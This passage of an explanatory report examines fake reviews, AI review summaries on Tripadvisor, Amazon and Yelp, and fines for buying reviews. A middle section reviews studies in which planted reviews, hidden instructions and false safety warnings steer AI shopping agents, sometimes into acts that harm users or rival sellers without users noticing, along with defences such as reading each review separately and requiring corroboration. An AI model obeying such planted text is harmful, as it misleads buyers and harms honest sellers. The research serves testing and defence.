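Participants didn't seem fully aware of how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27%. Helpfulness and influence differ somewhat, since a warning in the summary can put someone off a product even if they found the reviews more informative. Still, buyers who say they ignore AI summaries may be wrong.

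The strong effect of unfavorable summaries should be interpreted with caution. Participants may already have liked the products after reading the sellers' descriptions, which would leave little room for a favorable summary to raise a score on a five-point scale. The unfavorable summaries were also harsher than most real ones because they criticized every feature, and participants weren't spending their own money.

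### What a fake review is now worth

Everyone in the experiment had to read the reviews, but shoppers can skip them. On Trip.com, the summary drew people away from detailed reviews, which are the best protection against a bad summary.

In the example of the kettle with 80 genuine and 20 fake reviews, eight reviews mention a leaking lid. Suppose 1,000 people visit the page and, without a summary, 400 of them each read five reviews at random. Each reader has about a 35% chance of seeing a complaint about the lid, so about 139 people see one. If a summary that omits the lid reduces the number of readers to 250, about 87 people see one. The reader numbers are invented, but they show how a complaint about a seller's product could reach fewer people without anyone deleting it.

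By contrast, a summary can spread praise from fake reviews to more readers. Without a summary, each fake would have about 20 readers on these assumptions, and some of them might notice that it sounded like the others. If the fakes turn a theme green, everyone who reads the summary sees the result, but few will see the reviews that produced it. The star average already reached every visitor before summaries existed, so summaries have mainly increased the value of a fake review's text.

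A seller may also gain just from having a summary. Amazon shows one only when enough reviews share a theme, and Wang and Wang's estimate suggests that having one can raise sales by 16%. If a product has almost enough such reviews, a few fakes that repeat the same theme could raise sales far more by triggering a summary than by changing the star average.

In the earlier formula, summaries probably increase *w* × *v*, the gain from a fake review, while leaving its price *c* unchanged. They increase it most when the fakes change whether a complaint appears in the summary. If unfavorable summaries influence buyers several times as much as favorable ones, a seller gains more by keeping complaints about the leaking lid out of the summary than by adding another line about how fast the kettle boils, and a rival gains more by getting those complaints in.

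## Do customers review differently once a summary is shown?

Customers seem to review differently once a summary is shown, but researchers disagree about how. After summaries appeared, hotels on Tripadvisor got fewer reviews, while sweaters on Amazon got more. Some evidence suggests that reviewers repeat what the summary says, and other evidence suggests that they look for something it left out. These changes matter for fraud because a fake review has more influence when there are fewer genuine ones.

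### Fewer and kinder reviews on Tripadvisor

Tripadvisor began showing AI summaries for some hotels in November 2023, while Expedia had none. *The Effect of Review Summary*, a 2025 conference paper by Cheng, Gao and colleagues, compared reviews of the same 619 hotels on both sites, from three months before the launch month to three months after it. If a hotel got better or worse, its reviews should change on both sites, so the paper used difference-in-differences to isolate what changed only on Tripadvisor. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

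| | Change on Tripadvisor relative to Expedia | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New reviews per month | 18% fewer | 14% to 22% fewer |
| Average rating of new reviews | 0.056 stars higher | 0.007 to 0.105 higher |
| Average length | 4% shorter | 8% shorter to no change |
| Share that were strongly negative | 1.2 percentage points lower | 0.2 to 2.2 points lower |

The clearest result is that guests write fewer reviews once a summary is shown. Cheng and colleagues think guests see less reason to write when the summary has already made their point. In support, they found that the number of reviews fell by 22% where the summary drew on many reviews and by 13% where it drew on few. It also fell more where the summary was easier to read.

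The season could explain part of it. The comparison covers August to October before the launch and runs into February after it. If Tripadvisor's reviewers are mostly vacationers and Expedia's include more people who travel all year, Tripadvisor would decline relative to Expedia every winter. The researchers adjusted for differences between cities in each month, but that adjustment applies equally to both sites, so it would not remove a seasonal difference between them. Running the same comparison for the previous winter, before the summaries existed, would be a good test.

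Many reviewers may not have seen a summary. Hospitality Net's *Tripadvisor Launches AI-Powered Hotel Review Summaries* reports that Tripadvisor first showed the summaries to only some users, then extended them to English-language users in the United States and Canada over the following weeks. If half of potential reviewers saw one, an 18% overall drop would mean that about 36% of those who saw one decided not to write. That would be a strong reaction to a short paragraph, so something else probably contributed.

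### Which reviews went missing?

The conference paper attributes the drop mainly to strongly negative reviews, but its figures support only the weaker claim that these reviews fell faster than the rest. Suppose a hotel used to get 100 reviews a month, ten of them strongly negative. After an 18% drop it gets 82. If the strongly negative share falls by 1.2 points to 8.8%, about seven of the 82 are strongly negative. The hotel has lost about three strongly negative reviews (a 28% fall) and 15 others (a 17% fall), so most of the missing reviews weren't strongly negative.

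The share of harsh reviews fell by about two percentage points at hotels with fewer than four stars, and by about the same amount at hotels with below-median guest ratings. It hardly changed at better hotels.

The drop in strongly negative reviews could account for most of the rise in ratings. If those reviews give one star and the others average 4.4, a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the strongly negative share would raise the average rating by about 0.04 stars, out of the 0.056 that the researchers measured.

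The reason unhappy guests wrote fewer reviews is less clear. Summaries may help guests choose hotels that suit them, as Cheng and colleagues describe in their later paper. A light sleeper, for example, might read that a hotel is noisy and book another. But the light sleeper might also stay there, hate it, and not write a review because the summary already mentions the noise. In that case, the remaining reviews would make guests look happier than they are.

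The timing suggests that better matching can't be the whole explanation. A traveler has to read the summary, book, stay and then write a review, so many people who reviewed in the first weeks must have booked before the summary existed. But the later paper reports that hotels' performance improved, which fits better matching, so matching may still be part of the explanation.

### Do reviewers copy the summary?

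According to the conference paper, reviews became more like the summaries in their topics, sentiment, length and reading difficulty. Their wording also became less concrete. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these changes came mainly from inexperienced reviewers, meaning those who had written fewer reviews than the median.

The effect is tiny, and the evidence that it differs between inexperienced and experienced reviewers is weak. Topic similarity, on a scale where 1 means an identical mix of topics, rose by 0.007 overall, 0.006 for inexperienced reviewers and 0.005 for experienced ones. Of the two groups, only inexperienced reviewers showed a statistically significant increase, but the difference between the groups is well within the margin of error.

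The similarity may not come from copying either. Tripadvisor bases its summaries on recent reviews, so a summary and the next month's reviews may both mention a new pool because the hotel has one. If Tripadvisor had updated a summary by the time the researchers collected it, some of the later reviews would have been among its sources.

In their later paper, the same researchers report that guests did not imitate the summaries, and argue from this that better matching raised the ratings. Both papers study the same kind of summary on the same two sites, so the contradiction is a good reason not to rely on the earlier finding of imitation. That finding does have some outside support, however. In *AI in the Pen*, Wang, Liang and Wei (2025) cite work by Koo, Pu and Gao in which reviews became more similar to the summary after reviewers had seen it.

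Wang, Liang and Wei's own study shows more convincingly that a platform can steer what genuine customers write about. In April 2023 Yelp began displaying the words "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance" to people writing restaurant reviews, with a check mark for each topic they had covered. The researchers compared 2023 with 2022, using almost 1.6 million reviews of 46,190 restaurants. After the change, customers focused more on service and ambiance. Their reviews were about 4.8% longer, and there were about 2.5% fewer of them. A summary probably affects topics less than this checklist did, because it doesn't respond as people type.

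### More reviews for Amazon's sweaters

*Amplifying or Muting?* (Sun and Tong, 2026) matched women's sweaters on Amazon that had a summary with similar sweaters that didn't, and compared how their reviews changed. Summaries increased the number of later reviews but had no significant effect on ratings. Where the existing reviews were controversial, the increase in reviews was larger and the effect on ratings was less favorable.

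The abstract gives no effect sizes, and a study of one type of clothing could miss a rise as small as Tripadvisor's 0.056 stars, so the two findings on ratings may not conflict. The findings on the number of reviews do conflict. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Su and colleagues that, like the sweater study, found that summaries increased the number of reviews in online retail.

Sales could explain some of the difference between shops and hotels. Wang and Wang estimated that a summary raises an Amazon product's sales by about 16%, and more buyers can leave more reviews even if each is less likely to write one. A hotel has a fixed number of rooms and fills many of them through other sites, so a Tripadvisor summary can't add guests as easily. But this works only if summaries discourage Amazon's customers less than Tripadvisor's. With 16% more buyers, each 18% less likely to write,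 a product would still get about 5% fewer reviews, and sales would have to rise by 22% to keep the number steady.

The effect may also depend on the type of product. How a sweater fits depends on who is wearing it, so a tall buyer still has something useful to add even if the summary says it runs small. Amazon lets shoppers filter some clothing reviews to see those from people of similar height and weight. But a hotel's distance from the station is the same for everyone, so one mention in a summary may be enough.

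It is also possible that the extra reviews caused the summaries. A sweater that is gaining reviews quickly is more likely to have enough reviews on the same theme to get a summary. Matching solves this problem only if the matched sweaters were gaining reviews at similar rates before any summary appeared.

### Reviewers who add what the summary lacks

In May 2026, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, reported that reviewers try to be different from the summary. They studied two large Chinese travel sites, using the introduction of two kinds of summary as natural experiments:

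| | Summary of text only | Summary of text and photos |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that combine text and photos | Rose | Fell |
| What became more novel | The wording of text-only reviews | The photos in reviews that had both |

The researchers attribute this to reviewers wanting their contributions to be unique. When the summary covers only text, reviewers add photos or write something new. When it also covers photos, more of them stick to text, and those who post photos choose less familiar ones.

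Reviews could also become more novel on average without anyone trying to be different, if guests who would only have repeated the summary stop writing. That would fit the drop on Tripadvisor. The changes in photos are harder to explain this way, because the two kinds of summary had opposite effects on how many people posted them.

A review can be both imitative and novel if a guest follows the summary's list of topics and says something new about each one, for instance that the rooms facing the elevator are noisy. But such reviews should use more concrete words, and the Tripadvisor conference paper found less concrete ones. The type of product can't explain this conflict, since both studies are about travel, but the format of the summaries might. Tripadvisor's summaries list attributes with one-word verdicts, such as "Location: Convenient", which could work as a checklist, as Yelp's prompts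 did. No study has tested this directly. A site could do so by hiding the summary from a random half of its reviewers.

### If genuine reviews thin out

None of these studies measured fake reviews, so what follows about fraud is inference. Paid reviewers write for the money, so a summary that already covers their point gives them no reason to stop. If summaries discourage only genuine customers, each fake review will make up a larger share of the total.

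The table varies the number of genuine reviews for the earlier kettle but keeps their 3.9-star average and the 20 five-star fakes constant. The last column uses Zhai and Ching's mention counts for Amazon's themes.

| Genuine reviews | Fakes' share of all reviews | Star average | Fakes' share of theme mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 (16% more) | 18% | 4.09 | 29% |
| 80 | 20% | 4.12 | 32% |
| 66 (18% fewer) | 23% | 4.16 | 37% |
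| 40 (half as many) | 33% | 4.27 | 49% |

With only 40 genuine reviews, the same 20 fakes are a third of the total and supply about half of the theme mentions. But no study has found a drop nearly that large. An 18% drop, as on Tripadvisor, makes only a modest difference. If Amazon's summaries bring in more genuine reviews, fakes make up a smaller share of the total.

Fewer complaints would add slightly to the distortion. If the average of the 66 genuine reviews also rose by 0.056 stars, the kettle would show 4.20 stars instead of 4.16.

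A product also keeps the genuine reviews it had before the summary appeared, so a drop in new ones matters most for new products and for summaries based on recent reviews, such as Tripadvisor's. The Tripadvisor summaries in the study drew on 65 reviews on average, and some on as few as 20.

### If genuine customers echo the summary

Fake reviews can also change what genuine customers write about. Suppose the 20 fakes have filled the kettle's summary with praise for its speed and looks, and the summary doesn't mention the leaking lid. If later buyers take their topics from the summary, they will write about speed and looks too, and the summary will still omit the leak. If they prefer to add something new, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggest, a buyer whose lid leaks has a good reason to mention it, and the summary may eventually include it. This too is inference, and the evidence on imitation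 is too contradictory to tell which outcome is more likely.

Echoing would also make similar wording weaker evidence of fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software flags any review that closely resembles others, and that it flags half of the kettle's 20 fakes and 10% of its 80 genuine reviews. That is ten fakes and eight genuine reviews, so 56% of its flags are correct. If echoing raises the rate for genuine reviews to 20%, the software flags 16 of them, and only 38% of its flags are correct. In Zhai and Ching's data, fakes already resembled one another only slightly more than other five-star reviews did. With echoing, a platform that relied on wording would have to miss more fakes or delete more honest reviews, and the honest reviewers most at risk would be those who had read the summary before writing.

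## Can a few planted reviews steer an assistant that chooses for the buyer?

In tests, a few planted reviews (fake reviews written to influence an AI system that will read them) can steer a shopping assistant. In one large experiment, false safety warnings led language models to recommend an invented company about 60% of the time. Adding a short instruction stopped nearly all of these attacks, but only when the attackers didn't know about it. Most of the models were small or cheap, so assistants built on the best current models may be harder to steer.

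### Why a small change can flip a choice

A summary describes one product, so if 20 of a kettle's 100 reviews are fake, the summary will be somewhat too favorable. An assistant that buys a kettle has to choose between products. If it ranks kettle A slightly above kettle B, a few fake reviews can reverse the order, and the buyer gets B even though the evidence has hardly changed.

For a seller, what matters is how often assistants pick its product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products with their prices, ratings and review counts, but no review text. They varied these details at random and asked three language models to choose for a typical person. Then they fitted a standard formula for choices among alternatives, in which product *j* is chosen with probability

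*P*ⱼ = exp(*U*ⱼ) / (exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈))

Here *U* is a product's score, which rises with its rating and number of reviews and falls with its price. The table applies their estimates to a product that was originally chosen 10% of the time. The first row is theirs, and the others follow from their formula.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
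| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| The kettle's 20 fakes (3.9 to 4.12 stars, 80 to 100 reviews) | 26% | 45% | 29% |

The last row assumes that the formula still holds for a fairly large jump in rating. But a seller may not need 20 fakes. Four would raise the kettle's average from 3.9 to 3.952, which a shop that rounds to one decimal place would show as 4.0. Based on the first row, that could increase the kettle's share of choices by half or double it. At the earlier price of about $19 each, four fakes would cost about $76.

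The formula also suggests when attacking a rival would help a seller more than praising its own product. Suppose eight identical kettles each win 12.5% of choices. With the Claude Sonnet 4 estimates, a seller who buys 20 five-star fakes for its own kettle raises its share to 32%. Buying 20 one-star fakes for one rival raises it only to 14%, because the other six kettles also gain from the rival's loss. If there are only two kettles, the attack raises the seller's share to 94%, compared with 76% for self-praise. This fits the earlier evidence of attacks between neighboring hotels and very few attacks on Amazon.

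### Do assistants rely on ratings more than people do?

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models repeatedly choose one of two similar products to put in a shopping cart. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by roughly 34 to 81 percentage points. Among 30 people who made 1,500 such choices, the effect was 5 points, which could easily have been chance. A sample that small could miss a moderate effect, but not one as large as most of the models showed.

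The models seemed to respond mostly to which product had the higher rating, and little to the size of the gap. If so, a fake review matters most when it moves a product's rating above its competitor's. However, Allouah and colleagues found that when products differed only by 0.1 stars, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the best one about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%.

A buyer can change how much ratings count. When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user cared little about other customers' opinions, ratings had less influence and price had more.

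These exact figures probably don't apply to today's assistants, because all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Allouah and colleagues also found that a routine update to one Gemini model substantially changed which products it chose, so a seller can't count on a given number of fake reviews having the same effect for long.

### Orders hidden in reviews

Review text can mislead an assistant through prompt injection or false testimony. Prompt injection is text that contains instructions for the AI system, such as to recommend a particular product. False testimony contains lies about a product or company but no instructions. Software can look for instructions because genuine reviewers rarely have a reason to address an AI system. False testimony looks like any other review, so the assistant has to judge whether it is true.

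The largest dataset on prompt injection comes from a public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants tried about 272,000 times to get 13 models to take a harmful action, usually without telling the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was 4.8% in tasks where the model used tools such as shopping or email functions.

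The researchers consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, but they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary from the US government's AI testing center, reports that participants successfully attacked every model at least once.

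Injection succeeded much more often in a test shop where attackers could use only reviews, ratings and sellers' product information. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two browser agents, each running on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported success rates of about 42% to 69%. Attacks that harmed other sellers were the most likely to succeed. Attacks on the user worked about half the time and usually left the requested task largely intact, so the user might not notice the attack.

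The two studies measured success differently. The competition counted every failed attempt, while Wang, Li and colleagues used attacks they had selected after trial runs on other models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran some attacks that had already worked on at least one model, success rates ranged from 2.5% to 53% across models.

More recent models seem to resist hidden orders better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of about 3% to 4% for orders hidden in content that GPT-5.6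 models read. The attacks differed between tests, so these figures don't show which company's models are safer.

### Reading each review separately

Developers can also limit what an instruction hidden in a review can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an application that finds products in a category, such as toasters, and uses a language model to list each product's benefits and drawbacks from its reviews. If the model reads all the reviews together, an instruction in one review can change what it writes about any toaster.

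One remedy is to make the model quote the reviews that support each point. But shoppers would have to check the quotations, and these might not explain why the model didn't choose another toaster.

The researchers' more secure design has a model read each review separately and reduce it to fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". The application then combines the results and recommends the best products. An instruction in one review can't affect how the model reads the others, and no single review should have much influence. But a fake review can still praise a product in every category, and 20 fakes still count as 20 reviews. The fixed categories may also leave out something important, such as a kettle's leaking lid.

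Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested a similar design on a shopping agent that used GPT-4o. They added an instruction to one review of the product the agent would otherwise have bought. The unprotected agent visited that product's page but bought something else in 31.7% of cases.

In the protected version, a separate model gave each review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The buying agent saw only the median of each score and the number of reviews. This kept instructions hidden in reviews from reaching the agent, and the attack's success rate fell to zero. The agent completed about as many shopping tasks as it did without the protection, 22.4% compared with 21.8%.

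However, the tasks didn't really test whether the agent lost useful information. Each task specified certain features and a certain price, and GPT-4o had generated the reviews. An agent that has to learn from real customers whether a kettle leaks might do worse without the text of their reviews.

The median also gives some protection against false testimony. Suppose the kettle's 20 fakes all get the maximum support score. The median of all 100 scores then falls at about the 62nd percentile of the genuine scores instead of the 50th. Making the fakes more enthusiastic can't increase this distortion. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception by false information.

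### False warnings about travel companies

In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested how well fake reviews work when an assistant has to choose. They wrote 50 requests for recommendations for each of ten travel services, including surf schools, taxis and food tours. A model received each request with a page of reviews and listings, and had to recommend a company. A quarter of the reviews were planted to promote a company the researchers had invented.

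The main attack falsely accused the legitimate companies of endangering customers. The researchers compared it with other texts in the same place on the page:

| What the researchers planted | How often the model chose the invented company |
|---|---|
| Orders to the model | 66.0% |
| False safety warnings | 60.4% |
| False complaints of unethical conduct | 8.2% |
| Plain praise for the invented company | 6.8% |
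| Nothing | 0.7% |

The 60.4% seems to come from four of the six models in the study, and the last two rows seem to come from even fewer. But the false warnings beat the complaints of unethical conduct in all ten services, and by at least 22 percentage points on each of the four models, so the choice of models can't explain that difference.

Successful warnings usually worked by making the model rule out the legitimate companies. This happened in 97% to 99% of successful attacks on four models and 70% to 75% on the other two. These percentages are rough, because another language model classified the reasoning and agreed only moderately with a person who checked 100 answers. That model and the person agreed on the outcome 90% of the time.

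Attacks that get competitors ruled out could be more valuable than the earlier kettle calculation suggests, because a few false warnings on a page covering many companies may discredit all of a seller's main rivals at once. So far, the only evidence that companies use AI to attack rivals comes from Trustpilot, and it is weak.

Filters that look for instructions offer little help against false warnings. One commercial prompt-injection detector flagged 46% of the injected instructions and none of the false warnings, and another flagged 84% and 22%.

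### Differences between models and lies

Zendel and colleagues also tried false endorsements from official bodies and detailed comparisons that favored the invented company. The table shows how often each model chose that company:

| Model | False safety warnings | Detailed comparisons | False endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
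| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

The researchers emphasize that attackers can exploit a model's caution about safety. That seems right for Claude Haiku 4.5, which mostly resisted the other two lies. But detailed comparisons worked best on four of the six models, so safety isn't the only effective subject. Plain praise may have failed because it gave the model no particular reason to reject the other companies.

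DeepSeek R1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B have identical rates in two columns, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Leaving out either model would not change the overall pattern.

None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and several were small or designed to be cheap. Stronger models may be harder to steer with planted reviews. But shops that answer millions of questions have a reason to use cheap models, and Amazon already uses a small one to write its summaries.

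The results are harder to apply to real sellers because the company was invented. It had no customers to contradict the planted reviews, whereas a real surf school that was bad would probably have some genuine complaints. On the other hand, an assistant that searched more widely might notice that the invented company appeared nowhere else.

### How few reviews are enough?

The attack may work with much less than a quarter of the page faked. The researchers expanded the page for jeep tours to 120 reviews and varied how many were planted. With four planted reviews, two models chose the invented company in 74% of answers, compared with 78% when 32 were planted. Four reviews out of 120 would have only 3.3% of the weight in a plain average.

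The test was small, with 25 answers per model at each level. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite nearly always chose the invented company, so the test is more informative about Grok 4.3, which chose that company 52% of the time with four planted reviews and 64% with 32. With so few answers, that difference could be due to chance. Fake "upvotes" on the planted reviews made little difference.

A related experiment, *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026), tested 12 models with whole web pages promoting a fake brand. Zendel and colleagues report that a single such page in that experiment shifted up to 27% of recommendations to a made-up product.

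### When the assistant reads a live page

Zendel and colleagues also put a page with planted reviews online and asked four browser assistants for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack:

| Assistant | Chose the invented company after false warnings | After hidden orders |
|---|---|---|
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
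| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond the researchers' own setup. The percentages are less reliable, because they come from one page and few trials. The Codex browser's 20% is four choices out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The researchers don't seem to have tested the assistants on the same page without planted reviews, so it isn't clear how often Brave's assistant would have chosen the company anyway.

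An assistant often has to find a page before it can read it. To test this, the researchers gave a search system nine pages about taxis and ten about jeep tours. Two pages for each service contained some planted reviews. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then answered from the one, three or five pages that the system ranked highest:

| Search method | Pages read | Found a page with planted reviews | Chose the invented company |
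|---|---|---|---|
| Matching keywords | 1 | 59% | 30% |
| Matching keywords | 3 | 89% | 57% |
| Matching keywords | 5 | 98% | 50% |
| Matching meaning | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Matching meaning | 3 | 5% | 1% |
| Matching meaning | 5 | 70% | 31% |

The range from 1% to 57% mostly reflects how often the search found an affected page. When it found one, the rate at which the model chose the invented company was usually about half to two thirds. That rate was 98% when the researchers gave the model the original page directly. It may have been lower with search because the results also included clean pages.

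A shop's own assistant may not have this protection, because it already has a record of which reviews belong to the product a buyer asks about. But if the assistant read only a product's own reviews, and used them only to judge that product, a review on one page could not discredit every competitor.

### Requiring corroboration

The researchers' main defense was a corroboration requirement, an instruction to the assistant not to act on a serious claim unless independent sources supported it. The assistant had to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it were very similar in wording, timing or story. It could mention an unverified claim, but couldn't rule out a company because of it.

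They tested the requirement on three models and three services, with 450 answers in total. The false warnings' success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6% overall, with rates of about 1% for Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models still mentioned the warnings in almost every answer, but the share of answers that ruled out a legitimate company because of them fell from 91% to 4%.

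That is a large improvement for one added instruction, but the researchers tested it against the same planted reviews as before. An attacker who knew about the requirement could try to make the false claims look independent, which they didn't test. The instruction also covers only safety claims, although false endorsements and detailed comparisons worked about as well on most models. And it may make an assistant discount a true warning from the first customer to notice a danger.

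The assistant also had to judge from the page alone whether the reviews were independent, and accounts paid for by the same seller may look unrelated there. Zendel and colleagues suggest giving assistants the account histories and reviewer networks that platforms already use to detect fake reviews. A shop's own assistant could get this information more easily than an outside one.

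## What do platforms and sellers stand to lose?

Honest sellers lose sales to competitors who use fake reviews, and buyers end up with worse products. Platforms lose some trust but earn commission on the extra sales, so they have only a weak financial reason to remove fake reviews. Sellers who buy fake reviews risk large fines, though few have faced them. Platforms whose summaries repeat fake reviews seem to face little risk in the United States and more in the United Kingdom.

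### Misinformation and mistrust

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) separates two effects of fake reviews on Amazon. The reviews mislead people into buying worse products, and they make people doubt all ratings, including honest ones.

In their model, a product's quality is the chance that a genuine buyer has a five-star experience. A shopper who sees a rating that implies quality *R*, but suspects fraud, expects a quality of

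*p* × *E* + (1 − *p*) × *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the seller bought fake reviews, and *E* is the quality the shopper would expect if that were true. Suppose a kettle's rating implies that 80% of buyers are satisfied. If the shopper thinks there is a 40% chance of fraud, and would expect only 60% of buyers to be satisfied in that case, the expected quality is 72%. The shopper applies the same discount to a kettle with the same rating from an honest seller.

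To measure mistrust, the researchers asked 401 people to estimate the chance that the seller of each of ten Amazon products had bought fake reviews. The average estimate was 42% for products whose sellers had and 39% for products whose sellers hadn't. In a follow-up with 100 people, reading the reviews didn't make the estimates more accurate.

The answers may not reflect what participants believed. They earned *x* cents for answering *x*% if the product's seller had bought fake reviews, and 100 − *x* cents if not. Someone who believed the chance was 40% could expect to earn 52 cents by answering 40%, but 60 cents by answering 0%.

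The researchers then estimated how demand responds to price and expected quality, and simulated the market with and without each effect. The table compares each case with a market that has no fake reviews and full trust. The percentages come from the 2024 draft's totals for simulations in which sellers can change their prices.

| | Buyers' welfare | Profits of sellers who buy fakes | Honest sellers' profits | Platform's revenue |
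|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes, but buyers trust reviews | −0.8% | +30% | −3.2% | +0.7% |
| No fakes, but buyers mistrust reviews | +0.2% | −3.5% | −1.7% | −1.7% |
| Fakes and mistrust | −0.7% | +28% | −4.9% | −1.0% |

Mistrust alone slightly helps buyers, because sellers of good products have to compete on price when ratings don't set their products apart. Honest sellers lose in all three cases.

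The draft puts a buyer's average loss at 24 cents in one place and 15 cents in another, for products with a median price of about $24. Most buyers lose little or nothing. If the whole loss came from the roughly 168,000 extra sales that fake reviews produced in the simulation, the loss would average about $6.40 per sale.

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) found a much larger loss, about 12 cents per dollar spent. Their choice experiment didn't include price changes, but that can't explain much of the gap, since the Amazon loss was about as small when Gandhi and colleagues held prices fixed. A more likely reason is that only about one in six sales in the Amazon simulation involved a product with bought reviews.

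The Amazon model's quality estimates also don't match the ratings in the data. The model gives the average honest product a quality of 0.64, or about 3.6 stars on its scale, but the honest competitors in the data displayed about 4.3 stars. The simulated shoppers may therefore be too pessimistic about products with few reviews.

### Why deleting fakes quietly doesn't pay

According to the same totals, Amazon's revenue would fall by about 0.8% if it removed every fake review but shoppers stayed just as suspicious. If shoppers also regained full trust, revenue would rise by about 1%. Revenue would rise most, by about 1.7%, if the fakes stayed and shoppers trusted them. A platform therefore gains from appearing strict about fakes, and deleting them helps it only if shoppers notice.

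According to the draft's text, fake reviews slightly increase Amazon's revenue overall, but this contradicts the draft's totals. In the later version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform". Either way, the effect is small, and it doesn't include the cost of catching the fakes.

These are short-run estimates. Shoppers who keep buying disappointing products should eventually trust ratings less, so a platform that leaves fake reviews up will probably lose that trust.

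Osborne (2026) reports in *Five Stars Only* that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The investigation is still open, and the Bureau has made no finding against Amazon.

### Yelp's public warnings

When Yelp catches a business soliciting or faking reviews, it can put a public warning on the business's page for 90 days. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, compared 4,963 businesses that received these warnings between 2012 and 2023 with about 150,000 others.

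Ratings of the warned businesses began to exceed those of the other businesses nearly four years before the warning. The gap peaked at 0.32 stars about six months before the warning. It disappeared once the warning was posted and mostly did not return over the next three years.

When Yelp posts a warning, it also takes the offending reviews out of the rating. That alone could explain the initial drop, so the drop doesn't show that warnings are an effective sanction. A better test would compare these businesses with others whose fake reviews Yelp removed without posting a warning. A business whose rating returns to its old level has lost only what it gained by cheating, after benefiting for years.

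An experiment with 303 people gives better evidence that the warning itself does damage. Those who saw a warning about a café were less willing to choose it than those who saw none (4.3 compared with 4.8 on a seven-point scale) and less likely to read its reviews (65% compared with 78%).

Participants who saw the warning rated Yelp itself higher for integrity, at 5.2 out of 7 compared with 4.5 among the others. The wording of the questions partly explains the gap, because they asked whether Yelp was doing enough about fake reviews, and these participants had just seen it do something. Still, the result supports the idea that visible enforcement can earn a platform trust that quietly deleting reviews doesn't.

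### How a summary changes the incentive

The platform gains less than the seller from the 16% rise in sales that Wang and Wang estimated, because it would have earned commission anyway on sales taken from other products. If a summary brings a $25 kettle 16 extra buyers, but only four of them would otherwise have bought nothing, Amazon earns extra commission on four sales, which comes to $8 at a rate of 8%.

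If fake reviews make a summary more persuasive, part of the platform's gain from the summary depends on them, so it has slightly less reason to keep them out. Summaries could also increase trust if shoppers assume that the software has processed all the reviews and discounted the unreliable ones. The market would then move toward the combination of fake reviews and shopper trust that is most profitable for the platform.

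The platform publishes the summary as its own text. A shopper whose new kettle leaks may therefore blame the platform for the summary, rather than an anonymous reviewer as before. A court or regulator might do the same.

### Fines for buying fake reviews

The main US law against fake reviews is a rule by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews that misrepresent a customer's experience, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

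The FTC's rule applies to sellers and to the brokers who find reviewers for them, but not to ordinary customers who accept money for a five-star review. Rivals and buyers can't sue under it. FTC staff say the rule doesn't prohibit paying customers to delete complaints, although such payments may violate the more general FTC Act.

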